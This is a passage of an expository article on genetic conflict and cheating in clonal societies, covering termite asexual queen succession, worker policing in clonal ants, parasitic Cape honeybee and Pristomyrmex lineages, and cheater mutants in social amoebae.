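In some real mergers, soldier numbers do not fall as the model predicts. Padget and colleagues suggest that soldiers may take fewer resources to produce after a merger. Their model also treats each family as a single actor, which leaves out the competition among heirs. It assumes that termites do not favour kin, but hungry *C. secundus* do.

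### Queens that replace themselves

The Japanese subterranean termite *Reticulitermes speratus* replaces its queen differently, through a process biologists call asexual queen succession. Kenji Matsuura and colleagues reported in 2009 that the founding queen produces her successors asexually. She and the king produce workers, soldiers and most winged young sexually, but she also lays some eggs that lack the pores through which sperm enter, and these develop into daughters with no father. The king usually outlives her and mates with these daughters, so the colony's workers still have two parents.

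The queen's asexually produced successors are closer to half-clones, though Ed Yong's (2009) news article on the discovery, *Termite queen avoids inbreeding by leaving a legacy of clones*, describes them as genetically identical to her. If the queen has versions A and B of a gene, each asexual daughter has either AA or BB. Still, all of a daughter's genes come from the queen.

Suppose instead that a sexually produced daughter replaced the queen and mated with the king, her father. Half of her genes came from him, so her young would get three quarters of their genes from the king and only a quarter from the old queen. They would also have a one in four chance, at any gene, of inheriting the same copy from the king twice. This chance is the usual measure of inbreeding, which exposes harmful variants that a second, different copy would mask. An asexual daughter has none of the king's genes,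 so neither problem arises.

The table extends the calculation to later breeders, assuming unrelated founders that are not themselves inbred.

| Breeding pair | Founding queen's share of the young's genes | Chance of inheriting the same gene copy twice |
|---|---|---|
| Founding king and queen | 50% | 0% |
| King and sexually produced daughter | 25% | 25% |
| King and that daughter's daughter by him | 12.5% | 37.5% |
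| Sexually produced son and daughter | 50% | 25% |
| King and any later asexual queen | 50% | 0% |
| Founders' son and asexual queen | 75% | 25% |

The last row shows what can happen when the king dies. He cannot produce sons without a mate, so a son who succeeds him gets half his genes from the queen. Her share then rises to 75%, but inbreeding begins.

Asexual succession also lets the colony grow faster, because one nest can have hundreds of secondary queens (the record is 676). In *Inter-clonal competition over queen succession imposes a cost of parthenogenesis*, Wu, Fujita and colleagues count seven termite species that use it, including both lower and higher termites. In *Widespread occurrence of asexual reproduction in higher termites of the Termes group*, Hellemans, Dolejšová and colleagues (2019) argue that the ability evolved independently in three lineages, based on differences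 in how the eggs restore their second set of chromosomes.

The secondary queens compete over which of them will produce the next queens. Wherever the founding queen had two versions of a gene, two of her asexual daughters match only half the time, but each daughter's own asexual daughters are almost exact copies of her. Selection therefore favours lines that lay more of the eggs without pores, and lay them earlier, even if the colony already has enough queens. Wu and colleagues call this competition "cloneflict".

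Researchers genotyped 557 secondary queens from 28 colonies. Larger colonies had fewer clonal lines, and in five colonies a single line made up more than 90% of the queens sampled. One genetic variant was unusually common in these dominant lines, which suggests they did not become dominant by chance alone, although five colonies are too few to be sure.

The surplus asexual daughters grow wings and leave, but most fail. They made up about 34.5% of the females that Wu and colleagues trapped on the ground after a mating flight, but only 7.8% of those that had paired with a male and started a nest. An asexual daughter was therefore about 16% as likely as a sexual one to pair and start a nest. Because she carries twice as much of her mother's genetic material, her mother would benefit from producing her if she were at least 50% as successful, but at 16% even her mother does worse. The estimate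 rests on only about four asexual females among 51 founders, but reaching the 50% threshold would have required about 11. Like the surplus queens of *Melipona* bees, these daughters result from competition within the colony that harms the colony as a whole.

### Workers that cannot inherit

*A new narrative for social immunity research in termites* (Goes, Cole and colleagues, 2026) groups termites by their workers' chances of breeding. In most drywood and dampwood termites, nearly every helper can become a breeder and is therefore a potential rival. In *Reticulitermes*, young termites enter either a worker line or a line with wing buds early in development. Workers can still become neotenic breeders but rarely do in wild colonies, and the paper calls them "functionally sterile". Competition among them should appear mainly when the king and queen weaken or die. In many higher termites, workers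 can never breed, so they can pass on genes only through relatives.

If this account is right, sterile workers should always take on dangerous tasks such as cleaning infected nestmates, while helpers with a good chance of inheriting the nest should sometimes avoid them. Nobody has tested this properly across species. Only 12% of the disease defence studies that Goes and colleagues reviewed cover termites with fully sterile workers, and very few consider a worker's chances of breeding.

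Even a colony with sterile workers can have breeders from more than one family. One nest of the higher termite *Silvestritermes euamignathus* contained 59 neotenics descended from at least four different pairs. In another higher termite, *Nasutitermes corniger*, unrelated queens may found a colony together, end up in the same colony when theirs merge, or enter an established nest.

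## Clonal ants: policing among genetically identical workers

In a few ant species, whole colonies consist of females that reproduce without males, so nestmates can be genetically identical. These colonies are the closest natural equivalent to a society of copies, closer than termite colonies with asexual queens, where the workers still have two parents. Yet in at least two of these ant species, workers attack nestmates that lay eggs, and in one of them the victims usually die.

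### What relatedness predicts in a clone

An unfertilised ant egg normally becomes a male. In thelytoky it becomes a daughter, who gets both copies of each gene from her mother. Where her mother has two different versions of a gene, she usually inherits both, unlike the daughters a termite queen produces asexually, so she and her mother are almost genetically identical.

In a colony descended from one such female, a worker has a relatedness of 1 to her own daughters, her sisters and her sisters' daughters. If she eats a nestmate's egg and one of her own takes its place, she gains 1 − 1 = 0. Relatedness therefore gives a clonal worker no reason to compete over whose eggs survive.

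Policing can still spread if it makes the colony more efficient. This happens more easily in clonal colonies because policing doesn't replace workers' closer relatives with more distant ones, so any increase in colony output is enough to favor it.

*Non–nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant* (Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways for conflict to return. Colonies from different clones can fuse, or a mutation can produce a line of workers that escapes control and lays more than its share of eggs. If a single female founds each new colony, either all its members descend from a mutant or none do. But some clonal ants probably start colonies by splitting off a group of workers, which can include both mutants and non-mutants. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* describes a mutation with a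 large effect, which gives clonal raider ants queen-like bodies.

### Attacks on extra egg-layers in *Platythyrea punctata*

Colonies of the ant *Platythyrea punctata* have from a few to over a hundred workers. All of them can produce daughters, but usually only one does. In *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003) studied why. They split colonies in two, which allows workers separated from the egg-layer to start laying, and later reunited the halves. Nestmates then attacked the additional egg-layers, and few workers went on reproducing.

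Hartmann and her co-authors also changed the number of young in experimental colonies. Elisabeth Brunner's 2010 doctoral thesis reports that colonies given extra brood did not produce more offspring, and suggests that they may be unable to rear the brood of more than one egg-layer. If so, a second egg-layer's eggs are wasted, and the colony loses any work she neglects while producing them. This supports the efficiency explanation only indirectly, because the experiment added brood rather than egg-layers.

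Splitting a colony may also provoke some of the fighting. Brunner's thesis includes an experiment on another ant, *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, whose workers have a rank order. She and Jürgen Heinze either split colonies or removed only the queen, waited for workers to start laying eggs, and then restored the colonies. Nestmates attacked the dominant workers much more severely in the colonies that had been split than in those that had lost only the queen. Splitting can leave a high-ranking worker with the queen while a lower-ranking one begins to lay in the other half, so part of the aggression after a reunion may be about rank.

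Rank seems to matter in *Platythyrea* too. *Policing and dominance behaviour in the parthenogenetic ant Platythyrea punctata* (Brunner, Kellner and Heinze, 2009) found that the workers most active in policing were the ones whose ovaries developed after the old egg-layer was gone. They appear to be improving their own chances of reproducing, which brings no genetic advantage in a pure clone. The researchers suggest that fighting might benefit the whole colony by selecting the most fertile successor, and that colonies may not always be pure clones, because workers occasionally reproduce sexually or join from elsewhere.

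Later work makes the second suggestion more plausible. Unrelated *Platythyrea* colonies sometimes fuse, and Kellner and Heinze note in *Absence of Nepotism in Genetically Heterogeneous Colonies of a Clonal Ant* (2011) that this greatly increases competition to replace an old egg-layer. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues cite evidence in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (2013) that mixed colonies are common and that policing is more frequent where nestmates are more genetically varied. *Platythyrea* is therefore a poor test of whether a pure clone needs policing, and Teseo's team studied a species with more genetically uniform colonies.

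### Executions in the clonal raider ant

The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi* (formerly *Cerapachys biroi*), has no queens. Its colonies usually contain a few hundred workers, all able to lay eggs, which raid other ants' nests for brood to eat. Kronauer and his co-authors genotyped 225 workers from 22 colonies on the Japanese island of Okinawa. The workers belonged to two clones, which never occurred in the same colony. In nine colonies all the sampled workers matched at every genetic marker, and average relatedness within colonies was 0.99. (This figure is the share of matching gene copies, not relatedness compared with the wider population.)

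Raider ants also discriminate against outsiders, which helps keep the clones separate. Workers were significantly more hostile to foreign ants than to nestmates in eight of nine pairings between colonies of different clones, but in only two of ten pairings between colonies of the same clone.

A colony alternates between two phases. For about 18 days, the workers stay in the nest and lay eggs. When the eggs hatch together, the workers' ovaries shrink, and the workers hunt and feed the larvae for about 16 days. When the larvae pupate, the ovaries become active again. Teseo and colleagues moved larvae between experimental colonies and showed that larvae control this cycle. Ants without larvae developed their ovaries and could lay within five to nine days, while ants with larvae did not. *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect* (2026) identifies a likely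 signal, an airborne compound that only larvae make and that inhibits egg-laying in adults.

Over 13 months, Teseo's team monitored 11 colonies for attacks. Several workers would drag an ant out of the nest, pin her down with her legs spread, and bite and sting her for hours or days. Of 201 victims, 92.5% were especially fertile ants with four to six ovarioles (the egg-producing tubes of the ovary), a type that makes up about 5% of a normal colony. Of 198 attackers, 93.4% had only two ovarioles.

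About 85% of the attacks happened while the colony was raising larvae, when no worker should be fertile. The victims' ovaries were as developed as those of normal egg-layers in the laying phase. Most victims were about a month old, so they had just been through their first laying phase and had stayed fertile afterward.

Teseo and his co-authors suspect that the attackers recognise victims by their cuticular hydrocarbons, the waxy chemicals on an ant's surface, but say this needs confirmation. The trigger does not seem to be a general odour of fertility, because the victims' chemical profile also differed from that of normal egg-layers. The victims had less of every compound measured, as young ants generally do. However, they were identified by the attacks on them, so rough handling during those attacks could have changed their profiles.

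### Correcting errors or suppressing rivals

Workers in a clonal colony might attack an egg-layer because her reproductive timing doesn't match the colony's, or because she carries different genes that benefit from her laying. The attacks could look the same, but in the first case she should be genetically identical to her attackers.

The genetic tests found no such difference. In eight raider ant colonies, victims, attackers and other fertile ants were identical at six to eight variable markers. Two more colonies contained two genotypes that differed by one gene copy, but neither was unusually common among victims. So few markers could miss a mutation elsewhere in the genome, and Teseo and his co-authors accept that mutations may explain some cases. They give two reasons to doubt that mutations explain most of them:

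- **Frequency.** They estimate that between 0.09% and 0.9% of all workers are attacked, which seems too many for new mutations to account for. They think most victims differ in how their genes are switched on or off, and therefore in how strongly they respond to larvae.
- **Timing.** A cheating line would do best by laying extra eggs in the laying phase, when active ovaries are normal. Only about 5% of attacks took place then. An ant that lays while larvae are present is easy to detect, so it is a poor way to cheat.

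The attackers also had little to gain personally, since most were older foragers with the least developed ovaries in the colony. In *Platythyrea*, the most active police are likely successors to the egg-layer. The evidence for error correction is therefore strong in raider ants but much weaker in *Platythyrea*, where hidden genetic differences and fights over succession are hard to rule out.

Error correction can evolve only if the errors would harm the colony more than losing the workers it kills. Larvae that hatch at the wrong time would suppress other workers' ovaries, and Teseo and his co-authors argue that the cycle would break down without policing. They infer from the cycle's persistence that it is valuable. Colonies that ignored it could lay eggs more often, and should therefore have spread if nothing else mattered. The inference is reasonable, but it does not measure the harm that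 one out-of-step ant causes.

They compare the killings to an immune system destroying cancer cells, which also multiply because they no longer respond to the body's signals. They add that policing may have begun in a sexually reproducing ancestor, whose workers did have conflicting interests. If so, raider ants are using an inherited behaviour for a new purpose, and their case does not show that a clone could evolve policing from scratch.

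### Division of labour among identical ants

Out-of-step ants are an extreme case of differences found throughout a colony. Yuko Ulrich and her colleagues studied the more ordinary differences in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018). They put raider ants of the same genotype and age in groups of 1 to 16, marked each ant with paint, and tracked its movements with cameras. In groups of as few as six, some ants consistently spent more time on certain tasks than others, and this specialisation increased with group size.

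*Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (Ulrich, 2019) reports that ants in larger groups also lived longer and had more offspring, which grew faster. Small groups often left their larvae alone, which larger groups almost never did. In the team's model, conditions in the colony became steadier mostly because there were more ants and less because the ants specialised, so division of labour was not the main reason larger groups did better.

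The model needs no leader and no interaction between ants. It gives each ant a threshold for each task, meaning the level of need at which she tends to respond. When an idle ant encounters a need of strength *s*, the chance that she starts work is

*P* = *s*<sup>η</sup> / (*s*<sup>η</sup> + θ<sup>η</sup>)

where θ is her threshold and η sets how sharply she responds. Take η = 2 and two ants with thresholds of 5 and 20. At a need of 10, their chances of starting are 80% and 20%. If the first ant's work lowers the need to 5, the chances become 50% and about 6%. She therefore keeps doing most of the work, and the other ant rarely starts.

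Response thresholds explain only part of the division of labour. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 120 tracked colonies, some uniform and others an equal mixture of two clones, two ages or two body types. If two kinds of ant differ only in their thresholds, mixing them should make their behaviour diverge, because the more responsive kind does the work first. This happened with the two body types, but mixing had no clear effect on ants of different ages, and it made the two clones behave more alike. The model reproduced all the results only when workers could also differ in efficiency and larvae in how much care they demanded.

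Genetically identical ants also differ in how they defend the colony. In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a dead ant of another species into groups of four or eight raider ants, all 77 days old and raised in the same conditions. They repeated this three times with each group. In one trial, an ant met the intruder 14 times and never tried to sting it, while another tried in 13 of 18 encounters. Ants that were relatively aggressive in the second trial tended to be relatively aggressive in the third as well (correlation of 0.41 in groups of four and 0.46 in groups of eight). More exploratory ants met the intruder more often but were no more likely to attack it when they did.

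Nobody has fully explained where these differences come from. Some begin during development. *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment* (2025) notes that the larger raider ants with extra ovarioles, the type most often executed, also forage less. Experience may matter too. *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers* (2018) cites an experiment in which raider ants' individual experiences led to a lasting division of labour, but points out that the experimenters had not checked that the ants were clones.

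Genetic identity removes a worker's reason to prefer her own daughters to a nestmate's. But identical workers can still respond differently to the same larvae, and the colony's cycle depends on that response. Complete uniformity would not necessarily help either. If every ant had the same threshold for every task, they would be more likely to all leave the brood to forage at once. Raider ant colonies benefit from some differences between workers and kill the workers whose differences disrupt the cycle. Workers also share a single set of genetic interests only while they remain identical, which ends if the colony admits another clone or carries a mutant line into its daughter colonies.

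## Cape honeybees and Pristomyrmex ants: clonal lineages that stop working

Some clonal lineages have become parasites of the colonies they live in. Since 1990, descendants of a single South African honeybee worker have killed tens of thousands of colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. In the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, a line of large ants lays eggs in colonies where other ants do nearly all the work. A third parasitic line arose in a laboratory colony of clonal raider ants, from the same clone as the nestmates it now depends on.

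### Cape workers and their daughters

The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, lives in the far south of South Africa. Its workers cannot mate, but their unfertilised eggs usually become females instead of males. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that over 99% of the eggs laid by reproducing Cape workers become females, compared with under 1% in other honeybees.

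The cell division that makes an egg halves the number of chromosomes. In a Cape worker, two of the resulting nuclei then fuse, as if one were a sperm, restoring the full set. The two nuclei usually contain different versions of the mother's genes, so the daughter keeps both. Cape workers also shuffle genes between paired chromosomes much less than other bees do, which makes their daughters near-clones.

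Cloning increases what a worker can gain by laying. In an ordinary honeybee colony whose queen had ten mates, a laying worker replaces a brother (relatedness 0.25) with a son (0.5), a gain of 0.25. A Cape worker can replace a sister (0.3 on average) with a daughter (about 1), a gain of about 0.7. Her nestmates also have less reason to stop her. Her daughter has the same genes as she does, so the daughter is as closely related to the other workers, on average, as the queen's daughters are. On relatedness alone, the other workers gain nothing by eating the egg.

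A worker gains the most from cloning herself when her colony is raising a new queen, because her clone can then become the queen. *Sex and the single bee*, an article by the University of Sydney's BEE lab, describes how workers compete for this chance, sometimes so severely that the colony dies. Mated queens still produce most female Cape honeybees.

### The outbreak of 1990

In 1990, beekeepers moved many Cape honeybee colonies into the range of *A. m. scutellata*, a subspecies whose workers normally lay only male eggs. One commercial beekeeper moved 400 colonies. *Infestation of A.m. scutellata swarms by Cape honeybee workers* (Härtel, 2006) describes the result as a pest spread by human transport.

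BeeAware's *Cape honey bee*, a guide for Australian beekeepers, explains that Cape workers drift easily into other bees' hives. Once inside a *scutellata* colony, a worker can develop into a "pseudoqueen", with active ovaries and a queen-like scent. In queenless colonies her ovaries usually become active within eight days. Cape workers make far more of the queen's scent than workers of other subspecies do, and some develop their ovaries even while a queen is present.

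The host workers then raise the intruder's young. The parasites' eggs largely escape policing, probably because they resemble the queen's.

During the infestation the host queen disappears, so the colony stops producing host workers. The parasites' daughters also lay eggs but do not forage or otherwise help the colony. As the remaining host workers die, the colony usually collapses within a few months. Surviving parasites move on to other hives. Beekeepers call the process "dwindling colony syndrome".

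All the parasitic workers in the *scutellata* range have the genetic signature of one founding worker, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*. Cape workers differ genetically in how readily they dominate reproduction, and selection in host colonies favours the most dominant type. One lineage apparently outcompeted the others that arrived with the hives, and it spread over about 275,000 square kilometres.

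The South African government ordered beekeepers to kill every infested colony. It compensated commercial beekeepers who could prove they had complied, but the Agricultural Research Council's *The Capensis problem* reports that the losses continued. Estimates of the number of colonies lost in the early years of the outbreak range from 50,000 to 100,000. Beekeepers across the country lost 29.6% of their colonies in 2009–2010 and 46.2% in 2010–2011, and named the parasite as the main cause. *110th anniversary of the discovery of thelytoky in bees* (2022) puts annual losses at about 41% and also lists the parasite as a significant cause. These percentages include colonies that died for other reasons.

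The Cape honeybee lineage had lasted about 30 years when *New Scientist* published *A single honeybee has cloned itself hundreds of millions of times* (2021). The BEE lab puts the number of clones in the billions.

### Disagreement over the gene

In *A Single SNP Turns a Social Honey Bee Worker into a Selfish Parasite* (2019), Aumer, Stolle and colleagues traced the production of daughters to a SNP, a position in the genome where individuals differ by a single letter of DNA. They put individual Cape workers into small queenless colonies, each with about 1,000 young *scutellata* workers, and let the Cape workers lay eggs. They then used genetic markers to determine whether the offspring had one set of chromosomes, and so were male, or two.

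The researchers compared 21 workers that produced daughters with 21 that produced sons, all offspring of the same Cape queen. At one position on chromosome 1, every daughter-producing worker had two different variants, while every son-producing worker had two copies of the same variant. Four workers from the parasitic lineage matched the daughter-producing workers.

Aumer and her colleagues also proposed why the trait has not spread to other subspecies. They inferred that the variant works only when paired with a particular version of the gene found in Cape bees, and that two copies of the variant harm females. A female in another population that inherited the variant would usually lack that version and might be infertile.

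In their own data, only one of the 36 males that had mated with the queen carried the variant. Counting the queen's two copies of the gene, the variant's estimated frequency was 5.3%. At that frequency, only about one Cape female in ten would have the combination needed to produce daughters. Yet daughters develop from over 99% of the eggs that reproducing workers lay, which is hard to explain unless nearly all of those workers come from that tenth.

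Christmas, Smith and colleagues (2019) replied within months in *Social Parasitism in the Honeybee (Apis mellifera) Is Not Controlled by a Single SNP*. They searched honeybee genomes from around the world and found populations in which the variant is common but workers do not produce daughters. They also sequenced three Cape queens that had developed from unfertilised eggs, none of which had the variant. It is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for unfertilised eggs to develop into females.

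In 2020, Boris Yagound and his colleagues identified a different gene, GB45239, on chromosome 11. They fertilised Cape queens with *scutellata* sperm, then fertilised the resulting hybrid queens with Cape sperm. If a worker needs two copies of the Cape version to produce daughters, half of the workers in the final colonies should be able to do so. Only markers around GB45239 were consistently associated with the ability. Every Cape genome the team examined had the associated variants, and no other honeybee genome did.

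The trait is widespread among Cape bees, which fits Yagound's result much better than Aumer's. But the Sydney lab worked on both the rebuttal and the later study, so confirmation by another group would be valuable. *Identification of Multiple Loci* had earlier linked social parasitism to many parts of the genome, but Aumer and colleagues objected that it never tested which workers produced daughters and did not properly separate the trait from other differences between populations.

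Workers across the Cape subspecies can lay female eggs, but a single lineage caused the outbreak. So whichever gene is responsible, this ability does not by itself make a worker a parasite of other colonies.

### Cheaters in *Pristomyrmex punctatus*

Colonies of *P. punctatus* have no queen. Nearly all the ants are small, and they lay eggs when young and work when older. Some colonies also contain larger ants, which have more ovarioles and do little except lay eggs. These larger ants may have up to three simple eyes on top of the head and small remnants of wings, both features of queens in related species.

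Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2009), in *Cheater genotypes in the parthenogenetic ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*, used genetic markers to identify a separate cheater lineage of large ants, which arose within the species and reproduces without males. They found 30 genotypes in one population, and one of them consisted entirely of large ants in samples from 2001, 2005 and 2008. If the large ants had the same genes as their small nestmates, they could be the equivalent of queens. The small ants would pass on those shared genes by raising the large ants' young, and the colony would have a division of labour.

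Some large ants don't belong to the cheater lineage. They have genotypes that normally produce small ants, and they probably grew large because they had more food as larvae. Dobata and his colleagues suggest that the cheater lineage evolved from this flexibility, when selection favoured a genotype that always develops into the large form.

In the field, small ants reproduce less in colonies with a larger share of large ants. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Dobata and Kazuki Tsuji found that cheaters survived better and reproduced more than the workers they lived with, but groups made up only of cheaters produced no offspring. Cheaters can lay eggs, but they need other ants to raise the young.

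The same cheater genotype appeared in several colonies whose small ants had different genotypes, so it must move between colonies, though nobody has established how. These ants normally reject outsiders, but colonies sometimes fuse, which could bring in cheaters along with ordinary workers.

Mixing lets a cheater lineage reach new workers, but it does not lead to exploitation if no such lineage exists. Most of the colonies that Dobata and his co-workers sampled contained more than one genotype, and colonies without cheaters can also be mixed. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* treats these societies as an example of cooperation between unrelated animals, which can persist when each member benefits directly from living in the group. Kellner, Barth and Heinze (2010), in *Colony fusion causes within-colony variation in a parthenogenetic ant*, found the same kind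 of mixing in *Platythyrea* ants.

### Queen-like mutants in the clonal raider ant

A cheater lineage can also begin inside a pure clone. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* describes winged female pupae that Waring Trible and his colleagues found while screening laboratory colonies of the queenless clonal raider ant. No one had reported winged females in this species before. Eggs from the winged ants always developed into winged ants, even when normal workers raised them, and normal eggs always developed into normal ants, so the difference was inherited.

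The mutants shed their wings as adults. They have larger eyes and more ovarioles than normal ants but are only 4.2% longer on average, whereas true queens of two related species are 16–22% longer than their workers. Certain parasitic ants that have lost their own workers and live in the colonies of close relatives also typically combine a queen's features with a worker's size.

Raids begin when a scout finds another ant species' nest, returns and recruits a raiding party. Trible's team compared colonies of 16 mutants, colonies of 16 normal ants, and mixed colonies with eight of each.

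| Measurement | Normal ants | Queen-like mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs laid per ant per day | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Average raiding party in unmixed colonies | 8.75 ants | 3.87 ants |
| Average number of raids started in mixed colonies | 6.75 | 1.5 |
| Share of raiders in mixed colonies | 70.7% | 29.3% |

The mutants still did some work. Colonies made up only of mutants raided about as often as normal ones, and larvae in their care developed as quickly and survived about as well. The mutants' main weakness was that many died while emerging from the pupa, often with the old skin only partly shed, perhaps because of their bulky wings. All the mutants survived where they made up no more than 10% of the pupae, but only about 50% did where they made up more than half. Mutant larvae also survived less well when competing with normal larvae.

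Normal workers showed no aggression towards the mutants. Raider ants do kill nestmates whose ovaries stay active while the colony raises larvae, but that may not stop a lineage that lays extra eggs at the proper time.

The mutants matched their source colony at the first genetic markers the team checked. Across the whole genome, they differed consistently at 400 of 168,819 variable sites, and 364 of those were on chromosome 13. Normal ants in this clone have two different versions of a stretch of that chromosome containing 186 genes, while the mutants have two copies of the same version. One version can be lost when two nuclei fuse to make an unfertilised egg, so clonal reproduction can itself produce a daughter that differs sharply from her mother.

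Nine new single-letter mutations elsewhere suggest that the line was only a few generations old. Trible and his co-authors think the change on chromosome 13 produced all the queen-like traits in a single step, but they could not cross the ants to test this and cannot rule out the other mutations. *A supergene converts queen-destined larvae into a novel caste in ants* (Arsenault, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Trible co-authored, supports the general idea. In a species of moss ant, one block of linked genes is enough to turn larvae that would have become winged queens into wingless ones, though this does not show that chromosome 13 works in the same way.

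### Why high average relatedness was not enough

A colony can have high average relatedness and still contain a parasite. Suppose 90% of the ants in a large colony belong to one clone and 10% to another, unrelated clone. Two ants picked at random belong to the same clone with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so average relatedness is 0.82, higher than the 0.75 between full sisters in an ordinary ant colony. But an ant in the smaller clone is unrelated to the 90% of the colony that does most of the work.

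Selection within the colony depends on how well each lineage reproduces relative to the other. Suppose members of the smaller clone are cheaters that do no work but each lay twice as many eggs as a worker, and the number of young the colony raises is proportional to its share of workers. If every egg has the same chance of being raised, the ratio of cheaters to workers doubles each generation, however few young the colony raises.

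| Generation | Cheaters' share of the colony | Young raised, compared with a colony of workers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 82% |
| 3 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% |
| 6 | 78% | 22% |

By the fourth generation, a cheater has only 72% as many young as a worker in a colony without cheaters. But she still has twice as many as the workers around her, so her lineage keeps increasing within the colony.

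The raider ant mutants are a harder case because they share almost their entire genome with their nestmates. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule concerns the genes that affect the behaviour, and in the part of chromosome 13 that probably matters, the mutants match one another and differ from normal ants. A variant there could spread by making its carriers lay more eggs and forage less, even though the ants this harms are otherwise nearly identical to them.

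Cape parasites are also nearly identical genetically, but this does not make them work. When the last host workers die, the remaining bees would all benefit if some of them foraged, but they don't, and the colony collapses. Selection has probably favoured parasites that reproduce quickly in a host colony and then move on, rather than ones that can sustain a colony. All-cheater groups in *Pristomyrmex* fail in a similar way. High relatedness makes helping easier to evolve, but a lineage that has specialised in using other workers may no longer have the behaviour it needs to help.

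### How the hosts survive

In the calculation above, nothing stops the cheaters until the colony fails, so they can last only if they reach new colonies first. Suppose an infested colony would pass cheaters to three others if none of its neighbours were infested. Once two thirds of the colonies are infested, only one of those three transfers reaches an uninfested colony, and the infestation stops growing. This is one way to meet the general condition in *The evolution of manipulative cheating*, that cheats and cooperators can coexist only if something makes cheats more successful when they are rarer.

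*Pristomyrmex* cheaters have persisted alongside ordinary workers in one population for at least 25 years, and genetic estimates put their lineage at 200 to 9,200 generations old. Colonies with many cheaters produce fewer young, which favours colonies without them. The workers' hostility to outsiders probably also slows the cheaters' spread. In *Discrimination against non-nestmates functions to exclude socially parasitic conspecifics*, Nakamura and Dobata (2025) conclude that this hostility keeps out parasites of the same species. Nobody has measured how often cheaters enter new colonies, so the balance between their gains within colonies and their losses in competition between colonies is still an inference.

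In raider ants, the limit operates inside the colony. The mutants' lower survival offsets their extra eggs, and when they are in the minority, their share of new adults is about the same as their share of the colony. If they became common, more of them would die as they emerged. Kronauer and colleagues found that wild colonies keep other clones out, so the mutants might not spread far in the wild either. A mutant that arises inside a colony doesn't face that barrier, but its descendants would have to get past it to infest a colony of another clone.

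The Cape parasites show less sign of having reached a balance. *Scutellata* colonies have some resistance and react more strongly to repeated invasions. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that queens can also suppress parasitic workers by changing the secretions of the workers' mandibular glands. These defences have not ended the outbreak among managed hives, where beekeepers may be supplying the parasites with new hosts. In the national loss surveys, beekeepers who moved their hives lost an average of 35.5% of their colonies, compared with 17.2% for those who kept them in one place. Most African honeybee colonies do not live in apiaries, so the subspecies can survive while beekeepers lose a large share of their hives every year.

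## Social amoebae and tumours: how mutation breaks up a clone

A clone can stop being genetically uniform even if no outsiders join it, because cells sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA. The queen-like mutants in clonal raider ants arose this way. Researchers have studied the process more closely in social amoebae, which they can breed for hundreds of generations in months, and in tumours, which descend from a single altered cell.

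### The chance of a copying error

Suppose each copying has a chance *u* of producing a certain kind of mutant. The chance that one copying goes right is 1 − *u*, so the chance of at least one mutant in *N* independent copyings is

1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If *u*, the chance of a mutation per copying, is one in a million, the chance of at least one mutation is about 0.1% over 1,000 copyings and 63% over 1,000,000. A clone that grows from one cell to a million needs about a million divisions, so it will probably contain a mutant even though each division is very reliable.

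One mutant in a million cells usually makes no difference unless its descendants multiply faster than the other cells. If they multiply at the same rate, they remain about one in a million on average. If they multiply by 10% more than the others in each round of division, they make up half the population after about 145 rounds. If they multiply by 10% less, they soon disappear. A mutant can gain an advantage by dividing faster, by surviving when other cells would die, or by leaving its neighbours to do work that would reduce its own reproduction.

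### Amoebae that die to form a stalk

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, the cells release a chemical that attracts others, and thousands gather into a mound. The mound becomes a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. When it stops, about the front 20% of the cells form a stiff stalk and die. The rest climb the stalk and become hardy spores, which passing invertebrates probably carry to new places. The stalk and spores together are called a fruiting body.

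If all the cells belong to one clone, the stalk cells lose nothing genetically. Which cells die depends largely on their condition. Recently divided or poorly fed cells are more likely to end up in the stalk. In one experiment with genetically identical cells, those that began to starve four hours earlier were more likely to become spores.

Conflict arises when clones mix. Suppose two clones each supply 50 cells and the stalk needs 20. If both contribute equally to the stalk, each gets 40 spores. If one contributes no stalk cells, it gets 50 spores and the other gets 30. Strassmann and Queller's *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe* (2011) calls it cheating when a clone's share of the spores is larger than its share of the cells that gathered.

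### Breeding cheaters from a single clone

In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and her colleagues published an experiment that gave new cheater mutants a steady supply of cells to exploit. They started 24 lines from one clone. In each round, a million spores hatched, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies. The researchers then mixed the new spores thoroughly and put a million of them on a fresh plate. They did this for 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations.

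Biologists describe this as evolution at low relatedness, even though the cells in each line were nearly identical across the genome, because relatedness at the mutated gene was close to zero. A new mutant was one cell in a million, and the mixing scattered its descendants, so while they were rare they mostly shared fruiting bodies with cells that lacked the mutation.

To test for cheating, the team mixed evolved cells with equal numbers of cells from the original clone, which they had kept frozen. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, who later sequenced the lines' DNA, report in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023) that 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies alone, and in one line 69% could not. The original clone contained no such "non-fruiters".

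A non-fruiter grows normally while it has bacteria to eat. When it starves without other clones to exploit, its cells gather and die. Kuzdzal-Fick calls this "a dead end" in ScienceBlog's *Cheating cells are destined to fail*. In mixed groups, spore production fell sharply once non-fruiters outnumbered normal cells.

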